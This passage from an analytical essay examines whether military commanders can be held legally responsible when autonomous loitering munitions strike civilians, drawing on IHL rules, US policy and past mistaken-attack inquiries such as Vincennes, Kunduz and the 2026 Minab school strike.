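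Article 51(4) of the same protocol bans indiscriminate attacks. The ban covers weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the protocol requires and weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The usual historical example is the German V-2 rocket, which could be aimed at a city but not at a particular factory in it.

A weapon that nobody can recall after launch, such as an artillery shell, can still be used discriminately, provided that the choices made before launch confine the attack well enough. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, similarly conclude that it is unlawful to use an autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot limit as IHL requires, and "most likely" unlawful to use one whose effects the user cannot sufficiently foresee.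 They leave open how long before an attack the user may make these judgements. This gap is important for a munition that circles for hours, because a road that was empty at launch may be busy by the time it strikes.

Under these rules, a commander who pleads that nobody could direct the munitions or limit what they did comes close to admitting to an indiscriminate attack. If the commander answers that the search area and target profile limited the munitions well enough, then the commander had the kind of control that IHL demands, and the plea fails. The plea avoids both problems only if the loss of control was unexpected, for instance because a munition that had always stayed inside its search area left it.

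### What a commander must understand before use

In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, begins with the test results. Commanders need to know what the weapon was designed to do, how reliably it finds military targets and how often it has mistaken civilian objects for them. A high rate of such mistakes makes a weapon unlawful everywhere only if nobody could direct it at a military target under any conditions. A lower rate restricts where and when a commander may use it.

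Miller illustrates this with an invented weapon that hunts tanks and makes slightly more mistakes than a human would. Tanks travel on main roads, which run through towns. The commander could confine the weapon to stretches of road far from any town, release it when traffic is light and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Helicopters could support the infantry in the towns, where their pilots are better at telling enemies from residents. Miller considers control over time and place the minimum. To use the weapon closer to the towns, the commander might also have to mark areas where it may not fire, or have a person supervise it.

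Miller also thinks commanders may need to be able to decide beforehand what a supervised weapon does if it loses contact. Where the law requires supervision, the commander must instruct the weapon to stop attacking. In the minibus case, if the munitions had such a setting, the enemy cut the link but the commander chose to let them carry on without it. If they had no such setting, Miller thinks the commander should have planned the operation as if the munitions were fully autonomous from the start.

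Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, is more sympathetic to field commanders. Corn argues that a commander who releases a future weapon with somewhat humanlike reasoning must "essentially take on faith" that it will obey the law. The nearest comparison is a replacement soldier sent into battle straight from basic training, but even that soldier would quickly learn the unit's standards from its leaders, and the weapon would not. Corn therefore wants the decisive checks to take place before an army issues the weapon. Its buyers should define its task precisely, and lawyers who understand the software should review it. The weapon should also have to meet a stricter standard than a soldier does, partly because experts can examine software for defects more thoroughly than they can examine a person. Field commanders would then learn from the review where they may and may not use the weapon.

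Corn's own examples suggest that field commanders have more influence than this implies. Neither an anti-personnel landmine nor the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, can tell a civilian from an enemy. Corn explains that many states have banned the mine, but that the Phalanx causes little concern because almost anything that flies fast and low towards a warship is a missile. The two weapons differ in where people use them. A commander may have no influence over how a weapon recognises its targets, but has a good deal of influence over which people and vehicles it encounters, by choosing where to use it.

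West, a law professor who served as an armoured officer in Afghanistan, lists five things that a commander should know before relying on AI to choose targets:

- how many of the people and objects in the area are of doubtful status
- how well the system distinguishes military targets from civilians
- how often its data is updated, and how it weighs new data against old
- how strongly it leans towards holding fire when a target is ambiguous
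- whether it can spare targets that are lawful but that the commander's orders protect, such as a school the enemy is using

West says that the last two questions go beyond what the principle of distinction strictly requires. The first needs fresh information every time, because the answer depends on who is in the area. A commander can learn the answers to most of the others in training.

### "Appropriate care"

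American policy calls this standard "appropriate care". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. This was the current version of Directive 3000.09 when the president ordered its revision in June 2026. It does not define the phrase, but other passages indicate what it involves. Before most new autonomous weapons enter service, three senior officials must verify that testers have assessed them in realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that commanders have the training to understand the weapons' limits. Senior commanders must use the weapons in ways consistent with that testing and training. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off the attack or request input from its operator.

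The directive tolerates some mistakes, as it aims to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" and says that this does not mean never attacking. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior officials' review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the duty of appropriate care, so an officer who receives a weapon that skipped the review still has to use it carefully.

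The phrase "appropriate care" also appears in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text drafted by the United States in 2023 and endorsed by 54 states by September 2024. West notes that the phrase is not a term in IHL or international criminal law. She takes it to mean that commanders and operators make conscious decisions for the particular situation, informed by how the system works, their training on it, the target, the surroundings and the law. Breaching such a standard is not a crime, but a court or an inquiry can use it to help decide what a careful officer would have done.

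The American wording may change. Ruben Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the president's order. He objected that the 90-day deadline and the stated aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" raised doubts about whether anyone had analysed the risks, and he asked what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. The revision was due in early September and was still pending when Just Security wrote about it on 24 July. If the new text requires less testing, more commanders will have to launch weapons without knowing how often they go wrong, and the people who weakened the requirement will deserve more of the blame.

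### Five versions of the minibus strike

The following versions keep the 40 munitions, the jamming and the minibus, but change what the commander knew and where the attack took place.

In the first case, long trials that included jamming and civilian traffic have put the chance of a wrong target at one in 10,000 per engagement. The staff have checked the area, but a flaw that no trial had revealed sends a munition into the minibus. West, following the legal scholar Afonso Seixas-Nunes, distinguishes hardware malfunctions from software errors, but applies either term only to failures that nobody could have foreseen. The commander accepted a 0.4% chance of at least one wrong target in 40 engagements, but anyone who fires a weapon accepts some such risk, and the commander was not at fault in giving this order.

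Suppose the army issued the munitions in a hurry and nobody in the brigade has seen any test data. The commander's fault is launching them without knowing how often they attack civilian vehicles, which a commander must know to judge whether the attack is indiscriminate or disproportionate. If the data existed, or the attack could have waited for testing, the order breaches Article 57 even if the munitions hit nothing but tanks. The commander knew that the information was missing and went ahead, which is closer to recklessness than to an honest mistake, so ignorance is less of a defence here than it often is.

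As with the road full of evacuees, the risk that a 2% error rate poses to civilians depends on the place. Suppose again that the munitions have a 2% chance of attacking any particular civilian vehicle in the search area. In an empty desert, the staff have good reason to expect no civilian vehicles, and the minibus is there only because its driver is lost. West notes that even a weapon that cannot tell military from civilian objects can be lawful where only military ones are present. The commander did nothing wrong if reconnaissance that morning found nobody, but if the staff relied on a month-old map, the fault is failing to verify that the desert was empty.

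In a town where ten tanks are hidden among 300 civilian vehicles, the same munitions would hit six civilian vehicles on average, and the chance of hitting at least one is 99.8%. The commander is at fault for choosing to use this weapon there. West quotes the military lawyer Michael Schmitt, who holds that an autonomous weapon is lawful only where no other available system could achieve the objective with less civilian harm. Even if no other system was available, the attack was arguably indiscriminate, because the commander could not limit it to the tanks in that traffic. A commander who had calculated these figures might even have the knowledge that Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires.

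In the last version, which follows on from the freak failure, the same commander releases 40 more of the same munitions a week later, on the same terms and without any inquiry, and one of them hits a second minibus. Miller argues that only the first unintended attack of this kind can be truly unforeseeable. After it, the commander must investigate or report the failure and reconsider how far to trust the weapon, and is at fault here for ignoring the warning.

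A rough calculation shows how strong that warning is. Suppose the commander had been 95% sure that the tests were right and gave a 5% chance to a real error rate of 2% in the field. The chance of at least one wrong hit in 40 engagements is 0.4% if the tests were right and 55% if the real rate is 2%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the commander should now be only about 12% sure of the tests. The commander therefore no longer has the confidence that justified the first order when giving the second, even though the wording is the same.

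If tests have shown that a munition goes wrong in 2% of engagements, one wrong hit in 40 engagements is about what they predicted, so it would add little evidence about the error rate. But it would show that civilians were driving through the area, and a commander who ignored that would be at fault too.

### Must the commander foresee this harm?

Tracing works only if the person, while still in control, could foresee the later harm. The philosopher Manuel Vargas tested this with an invented manager called Jeff, who is cruel to employees while laying them off. Jeff had deliberately made himself into a jerk at 15 because he thought it would make him popular, and he could not have foreseen the layoffs then. Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied that it was enough if Jeff could foresee treating people badly in general.

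They disagree about how precise the foresight must be, and the same problem arises with the commander. No one who releases such weapons would ever be at fault if they had to foresee this minibus at this crossroads, and everyone would be if they only had to foresee that bad things happen in war. A reasonable middle course is to ask whether the commander could foresee this kind of harm from this kind of cause, namely that the munitions would mistake civilian vehicles for armoured ones. In the town, the commander could foresee this. After the first wrong hit, a repetition was also foreseeable, and a commander with no test data had no grounds for ruling it out. The freak failure is different, because the tests had given good reason to consider it a remote possibility.

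Enemy interference is harder to classify. Gallego warns that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to kill civilians in order to get host countries to restrict American forces. If an enemy hacker steered the munition into the minibus, the commander might have foreseen the harm but not its cause. Most of the blame would belong to the hacker, but some would remain with the commander if the brigade had been warned that the software was easy to hijack.

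### Fault without a crime

A careless order to deploy the weapon is not enough for an international prosecution, because neglecting precautions is not in itself an international crime. Even an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach of Additional Protocol I only if the attacker knows it will cause excessive civilian harm.

West and Miller both understate this difficulty. West proposes asking whether the commander reasonably understood the weapon, used it as intended and lawfully, and met a commander's duties when something went wrong. These are good questions, but she concludes that if any answer is no "and a war crime ensues", the commander is liable. When a munition picks the wrong vehicle, it is often unclear whether a war crime has occurred. Miller relies on command responsibility to punish commanders who fail to control the weapon, but that doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed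 a crime. Miller's list of precautions is more persuasive as a standard of care than as a basis for convicting commanders.

The comparison with the drunk driver has the same limit. A driver who carelessly got drunk and killed a cyclist is usually guilty of negligent homicide or a similar offence, not murder. National law contains such lesser crimes, but the Rome Statute has no equivalent for a careless attack. The objection therefore limits what a court can do to the commander but leaves open whether the commander deserves blame. The same fault may make the state responsible, support a charge under national law or lead to discipline without prosecution. If a court accepts recklessness as enough for guilt, the commander's choices before launch are also the best evidence of it.

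### Relying on the review, or having no alternative

A commander may answer that experts had approved the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and a brigade commander can hardly repeat the tests behind that review. Corn goes further and argues that the official who approved the weapon, rather than the field commander, should be criminally responsible for foreseeable failures.

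The strength of this answer depends on what the review covered. A review may establish that the munitions attack 2% of civilian vehicles, but not how many such vehicles are in the search area on a given night. A commander who relied on an official error rate that proved false has a good excuse for believing it, but one who sent munitions approved for open country into a town has no such excuse, because the review never covered that use. The review may also not have been thorough. Corn reports that very few states have a robust review system, and suggests that some buyers may have assumed that the producing country had already checked the weapon.

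Miller allows reliance on superiors only while it is reasonable. Higher command may deserve discipline if it gave a false account of the weapon's reliability, but the lower commander remains at fault if they should have known better, for instance because crews had been reporting wrong hits for a month. A procurement official who hid bad test results can also be fully to blame without reducing the blame of the commander who ignored the crews, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them.

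Having no alternative is a stronger defense. Suppose enemy tanks are about to overrun the brigade, the artillery has no shells left and the untested munitions are the only weapon that could stop them. The commander can no longer wait for test data, and saving the brigade is a large military advantage to weigh against the expected harm to civilians. Launching may then be the right decision, and calling it reckless would be unfair. If a general ordered the launch, much of the blame shifts to the general.

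The commander still has some choice in both situations, and may be able to narrow the search area, shorten the flight or have the munitions stop attacking if they lose the link. Military need does not make an indiscriminate attack lawful, so the plea helps much less in the town. It fails entirely if the commander had other weapons and chose the munitions because they were cheaper or put no crew at risk.

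### How much blame remains

The table gives the blame that these objections leave with the commander, from least to most.

| Version | Blame that remains | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tests, freak failure | None | Signs before launch that conditions differed from the tests |
| 2% rate, empty desert | None after a recent check; some negligence after a stale one | Reports of travellers in the area |
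| No test data | Considerable, and whoever issued the munitions is also at fault | An emergency with no other weapon |
| Second release after a wrong hit | Serious: reckless if the commander knew of the first hit, negligent if they should have known | An inquiry that found the cause and a repair that removed it |
| 2% rate, town | The most serious | Very little, since even an emergency would not make the attack discriminate |

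The commander who used the weapon in the town is more at fault than the one who released it a second time after ignoring the first failure. The first could expect several civilian vehicles to be hit, while the second faced only a risk, though a large one. The order could change if the failures continued. A commander who launches for a fifth time after four wrong hits, with no idea what caused them, can hardly claim to be taking a chance on a weapon that usually works. Miller accepts that investigators may be unable to work out why an AI system made a particular mistake, and says the commander must then either restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

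## What happened to commanders after mistaken attacks

When a careless attack is not a crime, the commander's superiors usually decide the consequences. No armed force is known to have disciplined a commander over a fully autonomous weapon. The closest evidence comes from attacks in which people relied on misleading information from a system or misread what they saw. In the five best-documented cases, the consequences for officers ranged from none to dismissal, and no court convicted anyone.

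### Air defences that misled their crews

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, a network of radars and computers that tracks aircraft and guides missiles, had measured the airliner's course correctly, but the crew mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the plane had been diving outside its normal air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry found that the plane had been climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

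Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the leaked findings blamed the operators, who had misread the radar data under pressure and passed it on to the captain, Will Rogers. This resembles the pattern Elish describes, in which the people at the controls protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame. But the Pentagon did not punish the operators either. Fogarty's panel recommended a letter of censure for Scott Lustig, the officer coordinating the ship's air defences, who had not adequately checked the information he gave Rogers. The letter would have stayed out of Lustig's personnel file, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci objected that after so much publicity "there is no such thing as a non-punitive letter". His covering memorandum to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances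 Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) approves the findings and withdraws the censure.

Carlucci and Crowe said that the crew's mistakes did not result from negligence and that Iran bore much of the responsibility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Carlucci also announced changes to the displays that showed operators an approaching target, which suggests that the equipment had made the error easier. The navy later awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit for his service in command. Because the crew were already in a fight and had only minutes to decide, the finding of no negligence is defensible for Rogers, who acted on what he was told, but less convincing for an officer whom the inquiry faulted for not checking.

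On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew of two. The system had misidentified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence under their rules of engagement. It blamed several factors, including overly broad criteria for classifying missiles, training that didn't prepare crews for false alarms, and the probable failure of the Tornado's identification signal.

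Ten days later a Patriot killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. According to Paul Scharre, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The battery was set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, so it fired. This is the closest of the five cases to a fully autonomous attack, although people supervised the battery and could have kept the launchers on standby. There is no public record of any punishment for either shootdown.

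The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance in 2005. It counted 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, so the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and even a very unlikely error could be expected to kill someone. No single crew could see this risk from its own screens. Whoever set the classification criteria for the whole force was better placed to see it, but an inquiry into one crew's decision is likely to miss a fault in those criteria.

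### Attacks in which people chose the wrong target

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people. The crew were looking for a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had captured. The aircraft's targeting system pointed them at an open field, so they searched for a building that matched a verbal description and settled on the hospital. A data link had also failed. Shortly before firing, the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to headquarters. Staff there had a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but they did not notice the match.

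US Central Command, which ran the war, published its inquiry in April 2016. It found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that this was not a war crime because nobody knew the building was a hospital. General Joseph Votel, the head of the command, said the term "war crime" is usually reserved for intentional acts. This test is narrower than the one in the Galić case, which includes recklessness. Sixteen people, including a general, faced administrative or disciplinary measures. According to press reports, one officer was suspended from command and sent out of Afghanistan, six people received letters of reprimand, seven received letters of counselling and two had to retrain.

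The strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 led to no punishment. American forces had been watching Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, from drones for about eight hours and thought his white Toyota was carrying a bomb. They fired a missile from a drone and killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The cameras worked, but the people watching mistook ordinary errands for preparations for an attack. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He noted that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though he thought this was easy to miss in real time. He called the strike an honest mistake, found neither negligence nor a breach of the law of war, and left discipline to the commanders. Two generals recommended none, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin agreed.

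Israel acted faster after its drones hit three cars of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza on 1 April 2024, killing seven aid workers. The army had approved the convoy's route, but the details did not reach the drone operators, who believed there was a gunman in the cars and could not see the charity's logos on the roofs in the dark. They hit the cars one after another as survivors moved between them. Four days later the army called the attack a grave mistake that had violated its procedures. It dismissed a colonel and a major and reprimanded three senior officers, including the general in charge of Southern Command. The Australian government sent Mark Binskin, a former head of its armed forces, to examine Israel's inquiry. He concluded that the army had not knowingly attacked the charity. When he reported in August, Israel's military prosecutors were still considering whether to open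 a criminal investigation.

### The school in Minab

The most important recent inquiry concerns the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, which American Tomahawk missiles hit on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. Iranian state media had earlier reported 182. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the preliminary findings, who said US Central Command had used out-of-date coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency's database still listed the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, although a wall had separated the two for about a decade.

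It is unclear how far AI contributed. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines data from many sources, to identify targets in the campaign. But in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blame people who relied on old information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report that the targeting software had displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored them to save time. Crust News, however, citing Bloomberg, says that the Pentagon's unpublished report criticises an "overreliance on AI". These accounts are compatible if staff trusted the software's list of targets and dismissed its warnings, but only the Pentagon's report could confirm that.

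The Pentagon had almost finished the report months earlier but had not released it by mid-October, according to the Bloomberg story. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that it would not come out until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Central Command had received an independent investigator's findings in April, and an official quoted by KEYT, a Californian television station, attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the organisation. There is therefore no official public finding on who was at fault, and no publicly known sanction. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported in September that Central Command had tightened its procedures and begun using more AI to check its intelligence.

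In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. The mission held that American forces were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, according to the Reuters story in Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The State Department did not consider the report credible. Some independent lawyers also had doubts. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticises the legal reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a stronger case.

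Even if the mission is right, "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the finding concerns a state, not a named officer. Its reasoning also applies poorly to the minibus strike. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, recounts that the mission concluded the missiles were aimed at the school building. Any recklessness was therefore about what was at the target, as in the Galić case, rather than what the weapon would hit.

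### Fault without a war crime

| Case | Deaths | Machine's role | Official finding | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | 290 | Tracked the airliner correctly, but operators misread the data | Mistakes, but no negligence | None; censure of one officer withdrawn |
| Patriot, 2003 | 3 in two shootdowns | Classified friendly jets as missiles | Tornado: faults in criteria, training and procedures | None publicly known |
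| Kunduz, 2015 | 42 | Pointed the crew at a field; a data link failed | Breach of the law of armed conflict, but no war crime | 16 people, from retraining to suspension from command |
| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | Supplied video that people misinterpreted | Honest mistake, with no negligence or breach of law | None |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | 7 | Cameras could not show the logos in the dark | Grave mistake that violated procedures | Two officers dismissed, three reprimanded |

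Kunduz is the clearest evidence that an attack can be a punishable failure without being a war crime, since the inquiry found that people had broken the law but ruled out a war crime. An honest mistake about the target usually defeats the charge of intentionally attacking civilians, but it did not protect the personnel responsible for the Kunduz attack from discipline by their superiors. An armed force can therefore discipline a commander even if no court could convict them.

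The armed forces punished people in the two cases where their inquiries found that someone had broken existing rules, but not in the two where they found mistakes without negligence. The severity of the sanctions did not depend on the number of deaths. These cases suggest that the brigade commander's career would depend heavily on the rules the army had written beforehand. If those rules limited the munitions to areas without civilian traffic, an investigator could easily show that the commander's order broke them. If the army had issued the munitions with no such limits, the investigator might class the same order as an honest mistake.

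Five cases are too few to establish this pattern, and they are famous partly because the victims were foreigners, allies or aid workers. They also don't show how an armed force would treat the commander of a fully autonomous weapon. In every case a person approved the shot or could have prevented it, so investigators could examine human decisions right up to the attack. After the minibus strike, they would have only the decisions made before launch. That might focus attention on the commander, or it might let everyone blame the software. The Patriot cases are weak evidence that people would blame the software, because the machine made the first error and nobody is known to have lost a job as a result.

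### Kraska's command accountability

James Kraska, a professor at the US Naval War College, argues that autonomous weapons create no accountability gap, because commanders are always directly and individually accountable for the weapons and tactics they use. He calls this command accountability. It is wider than superior responsibility, which requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and it doesn't depend on the commander's intent. Commanders answer to their military and civilian superiors for everything in their command, including how they organise their forces and which weapons they choose. Superiors can relieve them of command, reprimand them or deny them promotion, and can charge them under military criminal law if there is an offence. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, likewise thinks the debate has overlooked administrative accountability.

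Navies apply this idea to ships. In June 2017 the American destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors drowned. The captain, Bryce Benson, was asleep in his cabin. The navy still relieved him of command, and its secretary later censured him, although prosecutors dropped the criminal charges. Benson had no control over the ship in the minutes before the collision, but he was responsible for training the watch and for the orders he had left them. By the same reasoning, the enemy's jamming of the link would not protect the brigade commander from being relieved.

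Kraska argues that superiors can always hold somebody to account, even when a prosecution fails. They can also act on negligence, which the main war crimes do not cover, and they can act quickly, as Israel's dismissals showed. But Sparrow asked whether anyone can *fairly* be held responsible, and Kraska's argument does not establish that. If a commander's well-tested munition failed in a way that no trial had revealed, a general might relieve that officer because the troops had lost confidence in them. This could be reasonable without implying any blame, but people would probably take it as blame, which was Carlucci's objection to the letter for Lustig.

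Commanders are not always held accountable. The navy removed Benson from command after seven of its sailors died in a collision, but it let Rogers keep his command after his ship shot down an airliner, killing 290 people. The cases differ, since Rogers was in combat and collisions at sea are usually avoidable. Even so, they show that command accountability allows superiors to act but does not require them to.

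### Armed forces as their own judges

The people who decide whether to discipline a commander often share responsibility for what went wrong. A general who relieves a brigade commander may have approved the munitions, written the rules for their use or demanded faster attacks. After the Kabul strike, two generals recommended no punishment. One of them, Kenneth McKenzie, may have judged the matter fairly, but his own command had carried out the strike.

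Minab raises the same concern. Central Command oversaw the investigation of its own strike, and by July nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review, according to CNN reporting relayed by Crust News. An essay in Lawfare argues that the investigation should consider whether Hegseth's cuts to the military's system for reducing civilian harm helped make the attack possible. Yet it was Hegseth's advisers who said when the report could come out. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July.

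A biased inquiry is hard for outsiders to correct. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this law cannot provide the quick clarity the public wants after an attack kills civilians. One reason is that legality depends on what the attackers knew and expected, and the armed force holds most of that evidence. With an autonomous weapon, the evidence would also include software logs and test results, which are even harder for a bereaved family to obtain or interpret.

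Victims have no right to take part in most of these proceedings. They usually cannot question witnesses, see the full evidence or appeal, and any compensation depends on a separate decision. MSF asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created under Additional Protocol I, but the inquiry needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan and did not get it. Australia could send Binskin after the World Central Kitchen strike because one of the dead, Zomi Frankcom, was Australian, but few families in Kabul or Gaza have a government that can do the same.

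The objection is strongest when superiors decide to do nothing, because there is no trial or public reasoning for anyone to challenge. It is weaker against the Kunduz inquiry, which criticised the armed force's own people and led to action against a general. Armed forces also have an interest in finding out why a weapon killed the wrong people, since the same fault could kill their own troops, as happened with the Patriot. Some of the problem could be reduced while leaving discipline to commanders, for instance by appointing investigators from outside the chain of command, publishing their findings by a fixed date and letting victims submit evidence. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists what legislators, as another outside check, should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

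## Legal responses that hold individuals liable

Superiors can dismiss a brigade commander, but a criminal conviction requires a court. Lawyers have proposed several ways for courts to deal with a commander who pleads that nobody could control the weapon, ranging from accepting the plea to punishing people who were not at fault. Each proposal has to take account of the principle of no punishment without fault, which most criminal law systems share. Each should also make commanders more careful, because a conviction that doesn't change anyone's behaviour may only provide someone to blame.

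### Acquitting the commander

ICC judges would probably acquit the brigade commander under Article 30 as it stands. Crootof thinks acquittal is the right result when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly.

The judges' reasons would matter more than the verdict. If they acquit because the prosecution has not proved the mental element, a court can still convict a commander who sends the same munitions into a crowded town, since that commander may have known they would hit civilians. If they accept loss of control as an excuse, they protect both commanders, because jamming can cut the link in a town too. The excuse would also give armies a reason to buy weapons that nobody can recall. A court that wants to acquit the brigade commander should therefore rely on the mental element and reject the excuse.

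The main objection to acquittal is that it lets careless commanders go free along with blameless ones. The Lieber Institute essay warns that the law loses its preventive power when foreseeable injuries go unpunished because nobody explicitly intended them. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, an essay on lethal autonomous weapons systems, starts from the premise that people should be able to hold other people to account for killings, and argues for imputing accountability to humans where individual accountability is lacking. But convicting a commander whose well-tested munition failed in a way nobody could have predicted would be a poor way to provide that accountability, since the commander did nothing wrong. The objection to acquittal is much stronger when the commander ignored a known danger.

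### Stretching superior responsibility

Peter Margulies, an American law professor, proposed in 2017 that courts judge commanders of autonomous weapons by a standard he calls "dynamic diligence". Under this standard, armed forces would need a command structure staffed by people who understand learning machines and keep adjusting how humans and weapons work together. These people would regularly reassess whether a weapon still complies with IHL as it learns, and would limit how long and how far it operates and how much civilian harm it may be expected to cause. A commander who neglected these duties could be liable as a superior.

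Under this standard, a court in the minibus case would examine the choices made before the jamming. The commander had limited the search area to 36 square kilometres, but the court would also ask whether the brigade could have shortened the flight or had the munitions tested under jamming. Superiors need only take measures within their power, so a brigade commander would not be liable for failing to create a new command structure or retest an army's software. More senior officers would be responsible for those failures. This limit answers the objection that the standard is unfair to commanders, but superior responsibility still requires a crime by a subordinate, and a standard of diligence does not change that.

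Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". They adapt three duties that superiors have towards soldiers. The duty to train becomes a duty to design and test the system to comply with IHL and to update it to correct errors. The duty to prevent violations becomes a duty to monitor the system and be able to override it. The duty to discipline applies to the people behind the system, since punishing software makes no sense. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, because each has authority over some part of the system.

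Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating the system as a "digital co-perpetrator", an uncharged partner in the crime. People who knowingly contributed to its use would be accessories. The proposal relies on the ICC's 2014 judgment against Germain Katanga. The prosecutor had charged him as a principal in an attack on the village of Bogoro, but the judges convicted him as an accessory for contributions that included supplying weapons. Scharf and Bazzy infer that courts can punish someone who contributes to a system with foreseeable unlawful results, even if that person did not want those results.

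The Katanga judgment does not support that much. It applied Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute, which covers contributions to crimes by a group with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. The attackers at Bogoro meant to kill villagers, whereas the brigade meant to destroy armoured vehicles and the munition had no intentions. Scharf and Bazzy also say that the conduct they want to punish resembles *dolus eventualis*, which Justice in Conflict points out the judges in the same case excluded from Article 30.

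Scharf and Bazzy want judges to make these changes without a new treaty because they fear that negotiations could give states a chance to weaken the Geneva Conventions. This political worry is reasonable, but the Rome Statute still forbids judges from extending a crime by analogy. A legislature could adopt the theory openly, so that commanders would know about it before they gave an order.

### What the Gaza case study supports

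Scharf and Bazzy base their argument on decision-support systems, which recommend targets to people who then decide whether to attack. Israel used two in Gaza, Gospel for buildings and Lavender for people. Lavender scored Palestinians from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants, using data such as whether they had changed phones or belonged to WhatsApp groups. It marked anyone who scored above a threshold as a target, and the army could change the threshold. Scharf and Bazzy cite press reports that Lavender initially marked up to 37,000 men and was wrong about 10% of the time.

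If the 10 percent error rate held for all 37,000 men on the list, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of them. At the reported 20 seconds per man, one analyst could have approved the whole list in about five 40-hour weeks. The Israeli army disputes these accounts and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

Scharf and Bazzy also discuss the strike that killed Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, in late 2023. An AI tool estimated his location from intercepted calls. Officers approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and it killed more than 125 civilians. Scharf and Bazzy argue that AI complicates accountability here, but the tool seems to have helped find the right man. The harder question is whether the officers thought his death was worth that many civilian lives, and the software did not prevent them from refusing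 to approve the strike.

The main difference from a fully autonomous weapon is that a person could have stopped the attack. An analyst who approves a target in 20 seconds can say that they trusted the system or that superiors were demanding more targets, but they could still have refused. After the munitions lost their link, no one could check their choice of target or refuse to approve it. Scharf and Bazzy argue that prosecutors can and should find a blameworthy person because decision-support systems do not decide autonomously. Their case study is a good argument for investigating whoever set up a 20-second check, but a much weaker one for convicting the brigade commander.

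Treating an autonomous weapon as a commander's "digital subordinate" may help the commander avoid liability. If the weapon's communications link was jammed, the prosecution would still have to prove that the commander had effective control over it. A court could count the commander's control before launch, but it would then be judging the decision to deploy the weapon, which it could do without treating the weapon as a subordinate.

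### A separate offence of reckless or negligent deployment

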